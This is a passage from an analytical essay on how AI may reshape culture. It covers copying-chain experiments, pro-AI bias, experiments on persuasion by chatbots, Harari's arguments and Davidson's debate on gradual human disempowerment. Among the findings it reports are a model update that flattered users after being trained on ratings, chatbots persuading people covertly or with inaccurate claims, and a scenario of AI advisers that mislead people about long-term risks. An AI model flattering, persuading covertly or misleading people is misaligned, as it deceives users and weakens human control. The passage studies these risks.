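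Longer games with newer models produced different results. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models. Depending on the chain, the models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Nearly all rude and disrespectful language quickly disappeared. Texts also converged more strongly on common forms when the instructions gave the models more freedom, which suggests that AI will change culture more when it writes stories than when it paraphrases reports.

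Perez and colleagues measured this pull by fitting a straight line to each property of the texts, such as length:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the same process repeats and s is between −1 and 1, the value settles at I / (1 − s). They call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − s. Suppose we score texts for cheerfulness from 0 to 100, with I = 40 and s = 0.2. The attractor is then 50. A text that starts at 100 falls to 60 after one chain and 52 after two, while a text that starts at 0 rises to 40 and then 48. With I = 5 and s = 0.9, the attractor would still be 50, but a text that started at 100 would fall only to 95 after one chain. The method finds an attractor almost whenever the final texts vary less than the initial ones, so an attractor's strength is more informative than its existence.

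In the most detailed study so far, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran each text through 100 separate chains of 100 steps each. At every step, they told Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent.

One text was a short news story about a plan to renovate libraries in the city of Riverside. About nine of its 26 facts and details were left at the end, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Quotations and hedges (such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase") mostly disappeared within a few steps. This early loss matters most in practice, because few real messages will pass through 100 models but many could pass through three.

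Other texts lost their extremes:

- Ten descriptions of artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, with scores from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. They all ended up near 4.4.
- A balanced text about data privacy set out three points of view. On average, fewer than one of them survived. (The researchers counted keywords, so they may have missed some views that the model had reworded.)
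- When four arguments about a policy appeared together, the two that people usually find persuasive kept 25% of their key ideas and the weaker two kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy did about equally well.
- Posts that expressed disgust about a job almost always lost it. Only 4% still read as disgusted after 100 steps, and most had become hopeful.

People who read the end products rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and found them less balanced. So human readers might not correct the loss, and might even prefer the stripped-down versions.

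The studies seem to disagree about bad news, which survived well in the 2023 study but became softer in the 2026 one. They used different models and instructions, and they also measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which of the original details survived, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara rated the tone of the whole text. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, a study that used 1,068 human raters, suggests that both findings can be true, because a model may keep the negative details and add other material that keeps the overall emotion steady.

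These experiments are good evidence that models change culture in consistent ways as they copy it. Kulveit and colleagues expect more extreme ideologies and more compelling conspiracy theories, but the newer chains produced tidy, moderately confident text and kept the arguments that people already find strong. That might still do harm, since a society that loses its doubts and minority opinions will be slower to notice its mistakes. The experiments also had no audience choosing which texts to pass on, which is an important part of cultural evolution. A system that copied only the posts with the most clicks might favor extremes.

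### What owners reward

Suppose a woman shows two chatbots her business plan for a café. One tells her the plan is inspiring, and the other says the rent will use up her profits. She gives the first answer a thumbs-up. If a developer trains a model on millions of ratings like hers, the model will learn to praise business plans, even if nobody at the company intended this. Training a model on how long people keep chatting could have the same effect.

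Something like this has already happened. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse. It withdrew the update within days, partly because the flattery was so obvious that users made fun of it. A milder bias toward telling people they are right could last much longer, because fewer people would complain.

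If flattery became normal, ideas that make people feel good about themselves would have an advantage. Magazines and preachers have exploited this for centuries. But a chatbot can praise each person's own opinions, which a magazine can't do when all its readers get the same article.

The copying experiments may show the same pressure. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that anxious posts about a new job stayed anxious in 96% of chains when the model was writing for another AI agent. After a single further step, in which the model was told to share the message with a human reader, only 27% of the posts were still anxious and 55% had become hopeful. The share of angry posts that stayed angry fell from 94% to 59%. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training models to be helpful has taught them to be positive with people.

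This is plausible, but they didn't test a model without such training. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning, the later stage where developers shape how a model responds. The tuned versions drew texts toward politeness more strongly and made them shorter and harder to read, but they weren't much more positive. These were older models doing different tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it does show that a developer's decisions can change what survives copying.

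Human ratings could in principle correct a model's biases as well as create them, but this works less well if people have already picked up those biases. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people worked with a moderately biased AI system and copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If a company then trained its next model on such hiring decisions, the model would learn its predecessor's bias as though it were human judgment. There is experimental evidence that people copy the bias, but the idea that their decisions then end up in training data is still an inference.

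### What would benefit AI systems

The third possibility is that ideas spread because they help AI systems. The most relevant evidence is in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, in which Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but 75% of the models' lists of five suggestions included it, usually in first place.

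That could just be good advice, so Trabelsi and colleagues also gave the models details of real American jobs, asked them to estimate the salaries, and checked the estimates against official records. When the researchers swapped an ordinary job title for a matching AI-related one and changed nothing else, the estimates rose by about 10%, but the actual AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than the jobs they were matched with. In a wider comparison, all 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for similar jobs outside AI.

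If people follow this advice, more money and talent will go into AI. But this doesn't mean that the advice spreads *because* it benefits AI. The models may simply have learned it from the great many enthusiastic articles about AI that people have written, and AI companies stand to gain at least as much as the systems do. For selection to favor pro-AI ideas in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, several things would have to happen in turn:

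1. A model gives advice that favors AI.
2. People act on it and put more resources into AI.
3. Those resources go disproportionately to systems that give the same advice.
4. Those systems then spread the advice further.

Trabelsi and colleagues tested only the first step. The third step is probably the hardest to establish, because a general boom in AI would also fund systems that give balanced advice.

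There's also some evidence that models aren't consistently biased toward machines. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared models' stated views of algorithms and human experts with their bets on the two. The researchers repeated their tests with newer models in January 2026. The newer models stated a much stronger preference for algorithms than the older ones had, but their bets favored algorithms slightly less. Larger models were also better at betting on the stronger predictor. A model's stated preference for AI may therefore be a poor guide to what it will choose when accuracy counts.

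### Speed and the pressure to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will speed up cultural evolution. They think this would be dangerous even if human tastes still decided which ideas win, because AI could try out far more versions of a story or slogan and find the ones that best exploit human weaknesses.

An AI system could find more appealing headlines than a human editor by testing more of them. Suppose the appeal of possible headlines follows a bell curve. If an editor tests 10 random headlines, the best one will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical headline. If an AI system tests 10,000, the best will on average be about 3.9 standard deviations more appealing, which is about two and a half times as far above typical.

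Faster testing of headlines increases the effect of whatever selection pressure is already there. It will make the news better if accurate headlines tend to appeal more to readers, and worse if misleading ones do.

The need for human readers also limits how fast this can go. An AI system can write 10,000 headlines in minutes, but people have to read them before anyone knows which ones work. A small publisher, which lacks the large readership of a big platform, could use models as simulated readers. But Laurito and colleagues found that models and people often choose differently, so headlines picked this way might appeal more to other models than to the public.

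The speed of AI-driven cultural change may also leave people too little time to adapt. Societies took decades to learn about spam, online radicalization and addictive social media, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce subtler versions of all of these faster than people can learn to resist them. Sahoo proposes giving citizens' assemblies power over how companies use AI in culture, but concedes that the assemblies' 18-month cycles would be too slow, so the proposal also requires new kinds of AI cultural product to be approved before release. AI could also help people spot manipulation sooner, and nobody has yet measured whether the extra speed does more to help manipulation or resistance to it.

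All of these effects grow as people use AI more, and Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect that they will. Anyone can have a chatbot that is available at any hour and has unlimited patience, while few people have a friend like that. AI is also cheap and can tailor its work to each person, so its songs and stories can find an audience without being as good as the best human ones. Once enough conversation and entertainment runs through AI, people who avoid it will start to miss out. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of dealing with the legal system without a lawyer.

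These are arguments rather than measurements, and they don't establish what kind of culture AI will favor. But the experiments on AI-written text suggest one way the pressure could build. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people would have to pay for AI writing help to get past AI systems that prefer AI prose. Someone who sells handmade lamps might have to let a model rewrite her descriptions to get recommended, even if her customers preferred her own.

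## The claim that command of language is enough to reshape beliefs and institutions

Some writers think AI could change culture directly, by persuading people. A taste for AI-written prose would act more slowly, through millions of small choices about what to recommend. The best-known version of the persuasion argument is *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, a 2023 essay for The Economist by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari thinks that almost all culture consists of language. In his account, people created human rights, which aren't in anyone's DNA, by telling stories and writing laws, and created gods by inventing myths and writing scriptures. He says more than 90% of money is digital information, which has value because people believe the stories bankers and finance ministers tell about it. He therefore calls language civilization's "operating system" and argues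 that a machine that masters it could change everything built on it.

The printing press and radio spread ideas that people had come up with, whereas AI can produce new ones. Harari expected it to write the sacred texts of new cults, and to influence people through intimacy as well as argument. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thought Lemoine was probably wrong, but asked what else chatbots could get people to do if one could get an engineer to risk a well-paid job.

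Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) extends the argument from stories to paperwork. Assyrian merchants recorded loans on clay tablets, and destroying the tablet ended the debt, so the debt depended on the document. Harari went further at Davos in January 2026, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI," and listed law, books and religion. Judaism, for example, gives authority to people who have learned the words in its books. Nobody can remember all those words, but an AI system can, and Harari asked what happens to a religion of the book when the greatest expert on the book is a machine.

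Harari's argument differs from the evolutionary one, in which AI takes over some of the work of carrying ideas. In Harari's, people could still pass every belief to one another, as long as AI had introduced it. A company or government could also bring this about quickly and on purpose by telling its chatbot what to argue. But AI would have to be very good at changing minds, which isn't necessary in the evolutionary argument.

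### Why a law needs more than words

Harari moves from what institutions consist of to who can control them, and this step needs another premise. The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), agrees that language creates institutions. His formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, a piece of printed paper counts as ten pounds in Britain. But X counts as Y only while people collectively accept that it does. An eloquent passer-by can't marry two strangers, though a registrar who speaks badly can. Similarly, an Assyrian merchant could not have doubled a debt by describing it more eloquently.

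If Searle is right, a tax law written by an AI system would still be only a draft, even if it were better than any parliament's. Harari partly concedes this. At Davos, he asked leaders whether their countries would recognize AI systems as legal persons, which can own property and file lawsuits. Many countries already recognize companies this way, New Zealand recognizes rivers, and India recognizes certain gods. Human directors or trustees make the decisions in all of these cases, whereas Harari expects AI systems to make their own. But if AI systems need this recognition, command of language isn't enough, and legislatures can refuse to grant it.

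The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who moderated, raised a similar doubt about authors. People still enjoy watching Olympic athletes even though machines are faster, and she said she would value a book by Harari more than one by AI. Harari replied by asking whether anyone would follow a human financial adviser if an AI system gave better advice. Both could be right, because readers often care who wrote a memoir, while investors mostly care about returns.

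Speakers can also gain standing through words. Nongqawuse was a teenager, yet most Xhosa men obeyed her. An AI system could also rely on the standing of officials, by writing a minister's speech or advising a judge who rarely overrules it. Searle's account therefore doesn't refute Harari, but it makes his conclusion depend on how easily AI can persuade people, including people in office. Researchers can at least partly measure how persuasive AI is.

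### How easily people change their minds

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they seem. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and look for signs that the speaker is competent and means well. He thinks most propaganda and election campaigns change few minds, and succeed mainly when they tell people what they were already inclined to think. Research on campaigns supports him. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

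However, Mercier also thinks that good arguments persuade people, especially in conversation, where a speaker can answer objections as they arise. A chatbot with a large store of facts and unlimited patience might be able to persuade people in this way.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found early evidence that AI can change beliefs through language alone in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 argue against it over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

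Hause Lin and colleagues then tested whether chatbots could sway voters, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. Vargiu and Nai add that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

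Lin and colleagues found larger effects in similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Scientific American. David Rand, a senior author, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in the two countries changed how they said they would vote. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump.

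### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked for the cause of these effects. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models, covering 707 issues in all. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

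Personalization and scale mattered less than commonly feared. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point to its effect. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their fine-tuning.

Facts, or claims that looked like facts, made more difference. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

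Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model, a version of GPT-4o, to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive chatbots, though the system they tested relied on GPT-4o as well as the small model.

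The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at first, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves didn't seem to help. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

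It's less clear how much conversation adds to a good written argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive or personally tailored messages had no clear advantage over a generic message. The first result comes from a much larger sample, so it probably deserves more weight.

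### AI against expert persuaders

To find out whether skilled people could do as well, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The table gives the average shift on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political:

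| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for ordinary people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement wasn't statistically significant.

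AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. This is a problem for Mercier's view. He was right that people respond to reasons, but this protects them only if they can tell which reasons are true.

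AI also had an advantage in soliciting small donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

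A much smaller experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts that a participant had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of acts rated above 5. Among the 26 people in the comparison that tested arguments for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later.

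But unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same thing again, even if nothing has changed their minds. The comparison scenarios started near the middle of the scale, so they couldn't show how large this drift was. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation, but the result needs a larger test.

### What a paid conversation can't show

All of these experiments could greatly overstate AI's influence, because researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. Nature Asia notes that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In ordinary life, people can change the subject, hear the other side or never bring up politics. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

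These experiments could also understate AI's power to persuade, because participants met an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas someone's everyday assistant may have a lot of information about them and months to return to a subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest kept the normal version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

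Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the two effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

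One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely found an opening. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The average effect of hidden persuasion can be split into two parts:

average shift = increase in the share of people who received the argument × shift among those people

Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). It was 0.034, which implies a shift of only about 0.07 among the people reached. The average shift was therefore roughly a tenth of the 0.36 in the open group. Fewer people receiving arguments explains about a factor of two of that gap, and weaker or fading arguments explain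 the remaining factor of five. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden-persuasion group and 212 in the open group.

Small shifts might still add up over years. If each eight weeks of use adds a shift d, and a fraction k of the accumulated shift survives the next eight weeks, the total levels off at d / (1 − k). With d at 0.034, the total levels off at 0.057 if k is 0.4, and at 0.34 if k is 0.9, which is nearly as large as the shift from one open conversation.

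The result therefore depends on how much of the effect lasts. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after one month, which is closer to the lower of the two cases. Velez and colleagues surveyed people weekly and saw no clear sign that the effect was growing.

A company could try harder, but people might notice. Even with this restrained approach, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as biased. Hiding the intent to persuade also reduced persuasion in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026),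 where chatbots promoted certain books to shoppers. When labels and a briefing made the promotion obvious, 55.5% of shoppers chose a promoted book, compared with 40.7% when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its purpose.

These results suggest that secretly editing a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to change an election, but they are less reassuring about culture. Velez and colleagues tested one policy for eight weeks, using a chatbot whose bias came only from its instructions. Training can make a model more persuasive and give it a general outlook that appears in conversations about work, marriage or religion. Users can leave a biased chatbot for a better one, but this protects them less if all the major models lean the same way, as they seem to in favoring AI-written prose.

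### Does it take superhuman persuasion?

Readers of Kulveit's essay on the Xhosa argued about how persuasive AI would have to be to disempower people through culture. One thought it would need "superpersuasion", an ability to change minds far beyond any human's. Without it, in this reader's view, people who still had wealth and trustworthy AI assistants could easily keep ideas that circulate among AI systems from affecting their lives. The reader expected superpersuasion to arrive late because they thought intelligence alone doesn't easily change human minds.

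A reply called this framing misleading and gave the example of the philosopher William MacAskill. He is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use their money and careers to do the most good they can. MacAskill isn't superhumanly persuasive, but he helped develop ideas that led a substantial number of people to give up wealth or change careers. The reply predicted that advanced AI systems would be at least as good at this.

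The experiments don't settle the matter for either side. AI already beats champion debaters in text, so it is superhuman at persuasion in a narrow sense. But its advantage comes from typing speed and shrinks to a point or two within months, which falls short of the power the first reader had in mind.

The comparison with MacAskill is more useful because movements don't depend on a single conversation. Members repeat the ideas to one another, make friends in the movement and sometimes work for it, which reinforces beliefs that might have faded after one chat. None of the experiments measured this kind of reinforcement.

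The comparison also has limits. Effective altruism won over a small minority of people and had to compete with many other causes. Movements started by AI would have to compete too, and they would push culture as a whole in a harmful direction only if the successful ones had something harmful in common. But an AI system could start a movement without converting skeptics, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and it would only have to find the few thousand already inclined to join.

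## The reply that people will still choose what they consume

A movement or song created by AI still needs people to join it or listen to it. The researcher Tom Davidson builds on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Kulveit paper. He grants that AI may come to produce nearly all the culture people consume, but argues that people will decide which of it succeeds if they still hold most of the money. Davidson calls the notes "very rough" and says they came from a couple of days' thought, but they led to a long exchange with his opponents, including some of the paper's authors.

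### Who pays for culture

Davidson first considers who will have income once AI does all the work. People will stop earning wages, but some will own the companies, chips and land that produce the income. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily made copies should push their pay down toward the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them little to spend. Governments could also tax AI wages.

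If people still choose what they consume, an AI film studio would have to please human customers. Davidson accepts that an ideology urging people to die out could survive more easily than before, because its promoters would no longer need living workers. But he thinks few people would adopt it, since people have strong instincts against dying. Customer choice would affect even culture that passed only between AI systems. People prefer AI systems that are good for them, so systems whose shared habits harmed their users would lose customers.

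For less obvious harms, Davidson relies on people imitating those who do well. Suppose two brothers each get an AI companion. One spends his days being entertained by it, drops his friends and lets his savings run down. The other uses his to learn the cello and manage his investments. Their neighbors and nephews can see which brother is doing better and will tend to copy him. As a result, people who let AI exploit them would lose status and influence, while people who chose well would gain both. Davidson offers this as a counter-pressure and says the argument isn't conclusive.

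Before the damage became visible, a truthful AI adviser could tell the first brother where his habits were leading, or tell a president that current policy would end in the loss of human control. Davidson finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would ignore such a warning or fail to act on it together.

A commenter on the notes argued that AI could end the kind of scarcity that led the court of Louis XVI to read Voltaire. The court read him despite his hostility to it because hardly anyone else was as witty. Had there been an equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats, he might have displaced Voltaire. Suppose that groups favorable to humanity pay for only 1% of AI-made stories, but that this is enough to make those stories nearly as gripping as stories can be. People who preferred them could then choose them, and the other 99% wouldn't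 matter much. This is a good reason to doubt that AI's share of supply is a good measure of its influence, provided that ranking systems let people find the 1%.

Davidson therefore thinks the serious dangers are misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power among people. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even after developers solve alignment, but guesses that they are about ten times less likely than either danger. His guess covers the economy and the state as well as culture, and no calculation supports it.

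Consumer demand also protects people only in proportion to their wealth. If a few thousand people owned nearly everything, the market would supply the culture they wanted. Humanity would still be in charge in a sense, but most people would have very little say.

### Where demand comes from

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. One of the Kulveit paper's authors objected in the thread that culture largely creates those preferences, so a system that produces most of the culture also shapes what people want to buy. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives the example of the large crosses on Alpine summits. It's hard to think of a biological need for carrying a cross up a three-kilometer mountain. People did it because they had learned from their culture to value it. If people learned from AI-made culture to want something equally costly, they would spend their money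 on it, and the market would supply it efficiently.

Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that make the culture, so they will control its influence too. Another participant asked why, then, people already produce clickbait. If a company's AI accounts compete for clicks, its shareholders own the accounts but mostly want them to make money. Each company does best by publishing whatever holds attention, and no owner chooses the culture that results. This objection seems right, although it makes the problem one of commercial incentives, which governments can regulate.

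The two sides also argued about whether wealth protects people from bad ideas. The paper's author claimed that Elon Musk holds ideas that are bad for him. He also claimed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replied that ideas of this kind have generally reduced Musk's power, and that Musk is still exceptionally productive. Davidson added that other people wouldn't copy an idea if it had left Musk addicted to his phone.

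Davidson's reply defends people's influence more than their well-being. If people copy the successful, ideas that bring success will spread, even if they make successful people miserable. Success is also relative, so an investor who hands every decision to an AI system may overtake her rivals, who then do the same to keep up. She ends up with a larger share of what people control, while people as a whole control less. Davidson raises this possibility himself when he argues against his own view.

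Imitation also works only if some people have avoided the harm, as the Xhosa who kept their cattle did. If everyone used similar AI companions from childhood, there might be nobody visibly better off to imitate.

In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave the English aristocracy as an example of rich people who lost out anyway. He said they owned the land before the Industrial Revolution, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understood, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. But he admitted he had no decisive argument against the possibility that people could live off a small share of AI's output forever.

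In the thread, the paper's author noted that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say over them. The commenter who had brought up Voltaire replied that kings didn't lose power slowly and unnoticed. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and a later revolt overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. The commenter thought writers also played a part, though a smaller one, because some kings and nobles sincerely came to agree with them and gave up power they could have kept. Those nobles were rich and freely chose what they read, and they still lost influence partly because of their reading.

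Later in the discussion, Davidson conceded that ordinary economic competition could push culture toward handing power to AI even while people still owned the wealth. He was less sure that this would be bad, since he thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could turn out very well.

A commenter on the Xhosa essay accepted that AI-made culture might lead many people to waste their resources, but objected to treating this as a special crisis. The commenter thought people would probably make poor use of immense wealth anyway, and that the extra loss from AI-made culture could be small by comparison. This argument addresses how bad the outcome would be, not whether demand would prevent it.

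### Advisers that play down the loss

Davidson also wrote a "steelman", the best case he could make for the view he was criticizing. In this scenario, about 20 companies build the leading AI systems and hundreds more adapt them for particular customers. The systems don't try to seize power, but they pursue some worthless ends of their own. Using them still gives people an advantage over rivals, and people adopt beliefs that justify using them. For instance, they decide that an AI's projects are as worthy as anyone's, or that they needn't care what happens in 20 years.

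People in this scenario increasingly don't want to hear that humanity is squandering its future, so most choose AI advisers that play down the loss. These advisers are accurate on anything users can check and misleading mainly about long-term risks. Some companies still sell candid advisers, but other companies' customers deny that those advisers are more honest, treat their warnings as personal attacks and ignore rigorous studies that show the difference. The people who heed the warnings use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

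Here demand causes the loss. Nobody has to force a misleading adviser on anyone, because people pay for it.

Davidson then tried to construct a version of the scenario in which the alignment problem had been solved. Companies would know how to build truthful AI but wouldn't offer it, because it made them look bad and customers preferred flattery. They might not admit this even internally, so their own executives could end up without an honest adviser. Governments would want AI that praised their motives. The few people who still cared about the truth could invest their money and keep their share of total wealth, but if that share were below 1%, it might not let them shape much of the future. They would also be outvoted on how humanity should use its resources.

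Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still doubted that it was a large risk. He argued that developers will have to make AI truthful about things people can check, and that this honesty may carry over to things they can't. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want the truth, and could use candid models internally even if the company didn't sell them. He later accepted that advisers might fail to warn people about a future much worse than it could have been, which he thought more plausible than failing to warn them that everyone would die. One of his critics asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today.

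Users might also recognize the bias and keep using AI anyway. Duvenaud expects people to notice some of AI's biases but still find it the most trustworthy source available to almost everyone. He compares it to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political topics but still usually the best option for people who don't know an expert. People already seem to use AI without trusting it much. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that 49% of 9,000 people in eight countries used AI at least weekly, but only 17% said they trusted it.

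### AI's share of what people read and hear

If demand restrains AI-made culture, AI's share of consumption should be well below its share of production. Music offers the clearest comparison because Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes both numbers. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

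Much of that small share isn't real listening. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means bots played them to collect royalties. If that figure still held, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported in the spring that the AI share of daily uploads had reached about 44%, without a matching sustained rise in listening.

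However, Deezer removes AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so the low share reflects company policy as well as listeners' tastes. Belfiore (2026) reported in July, in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, that the company had also announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months. Any new upload also has to compete with decades of famous songs. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with new songs by unknown human musicians, most of which probably get few plays too.

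Written articles show a similar gap. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that AI was the main writer of 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite's earlier *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, which used data from June 2025, found that AI-generated articles made up 14% of the articles on Google's first two pages of results and 7% of those in first place. They also made up 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

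Graphite is a marketing agency that advises companies on getting found online. It suspects that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025 because publishers found that AI-written articles do badly in search. If so, the lack of an audience has already limited supply, much as Davidson would predict. But that limit came from Google's ranking system, before most readers had a chance to choose. The gap between AI's share of new articles and its share of search results also looks larger than it is, because search results include articles from before ChatGPT existed. Graphite didn't measure how many people read AI-written or human-written articles.

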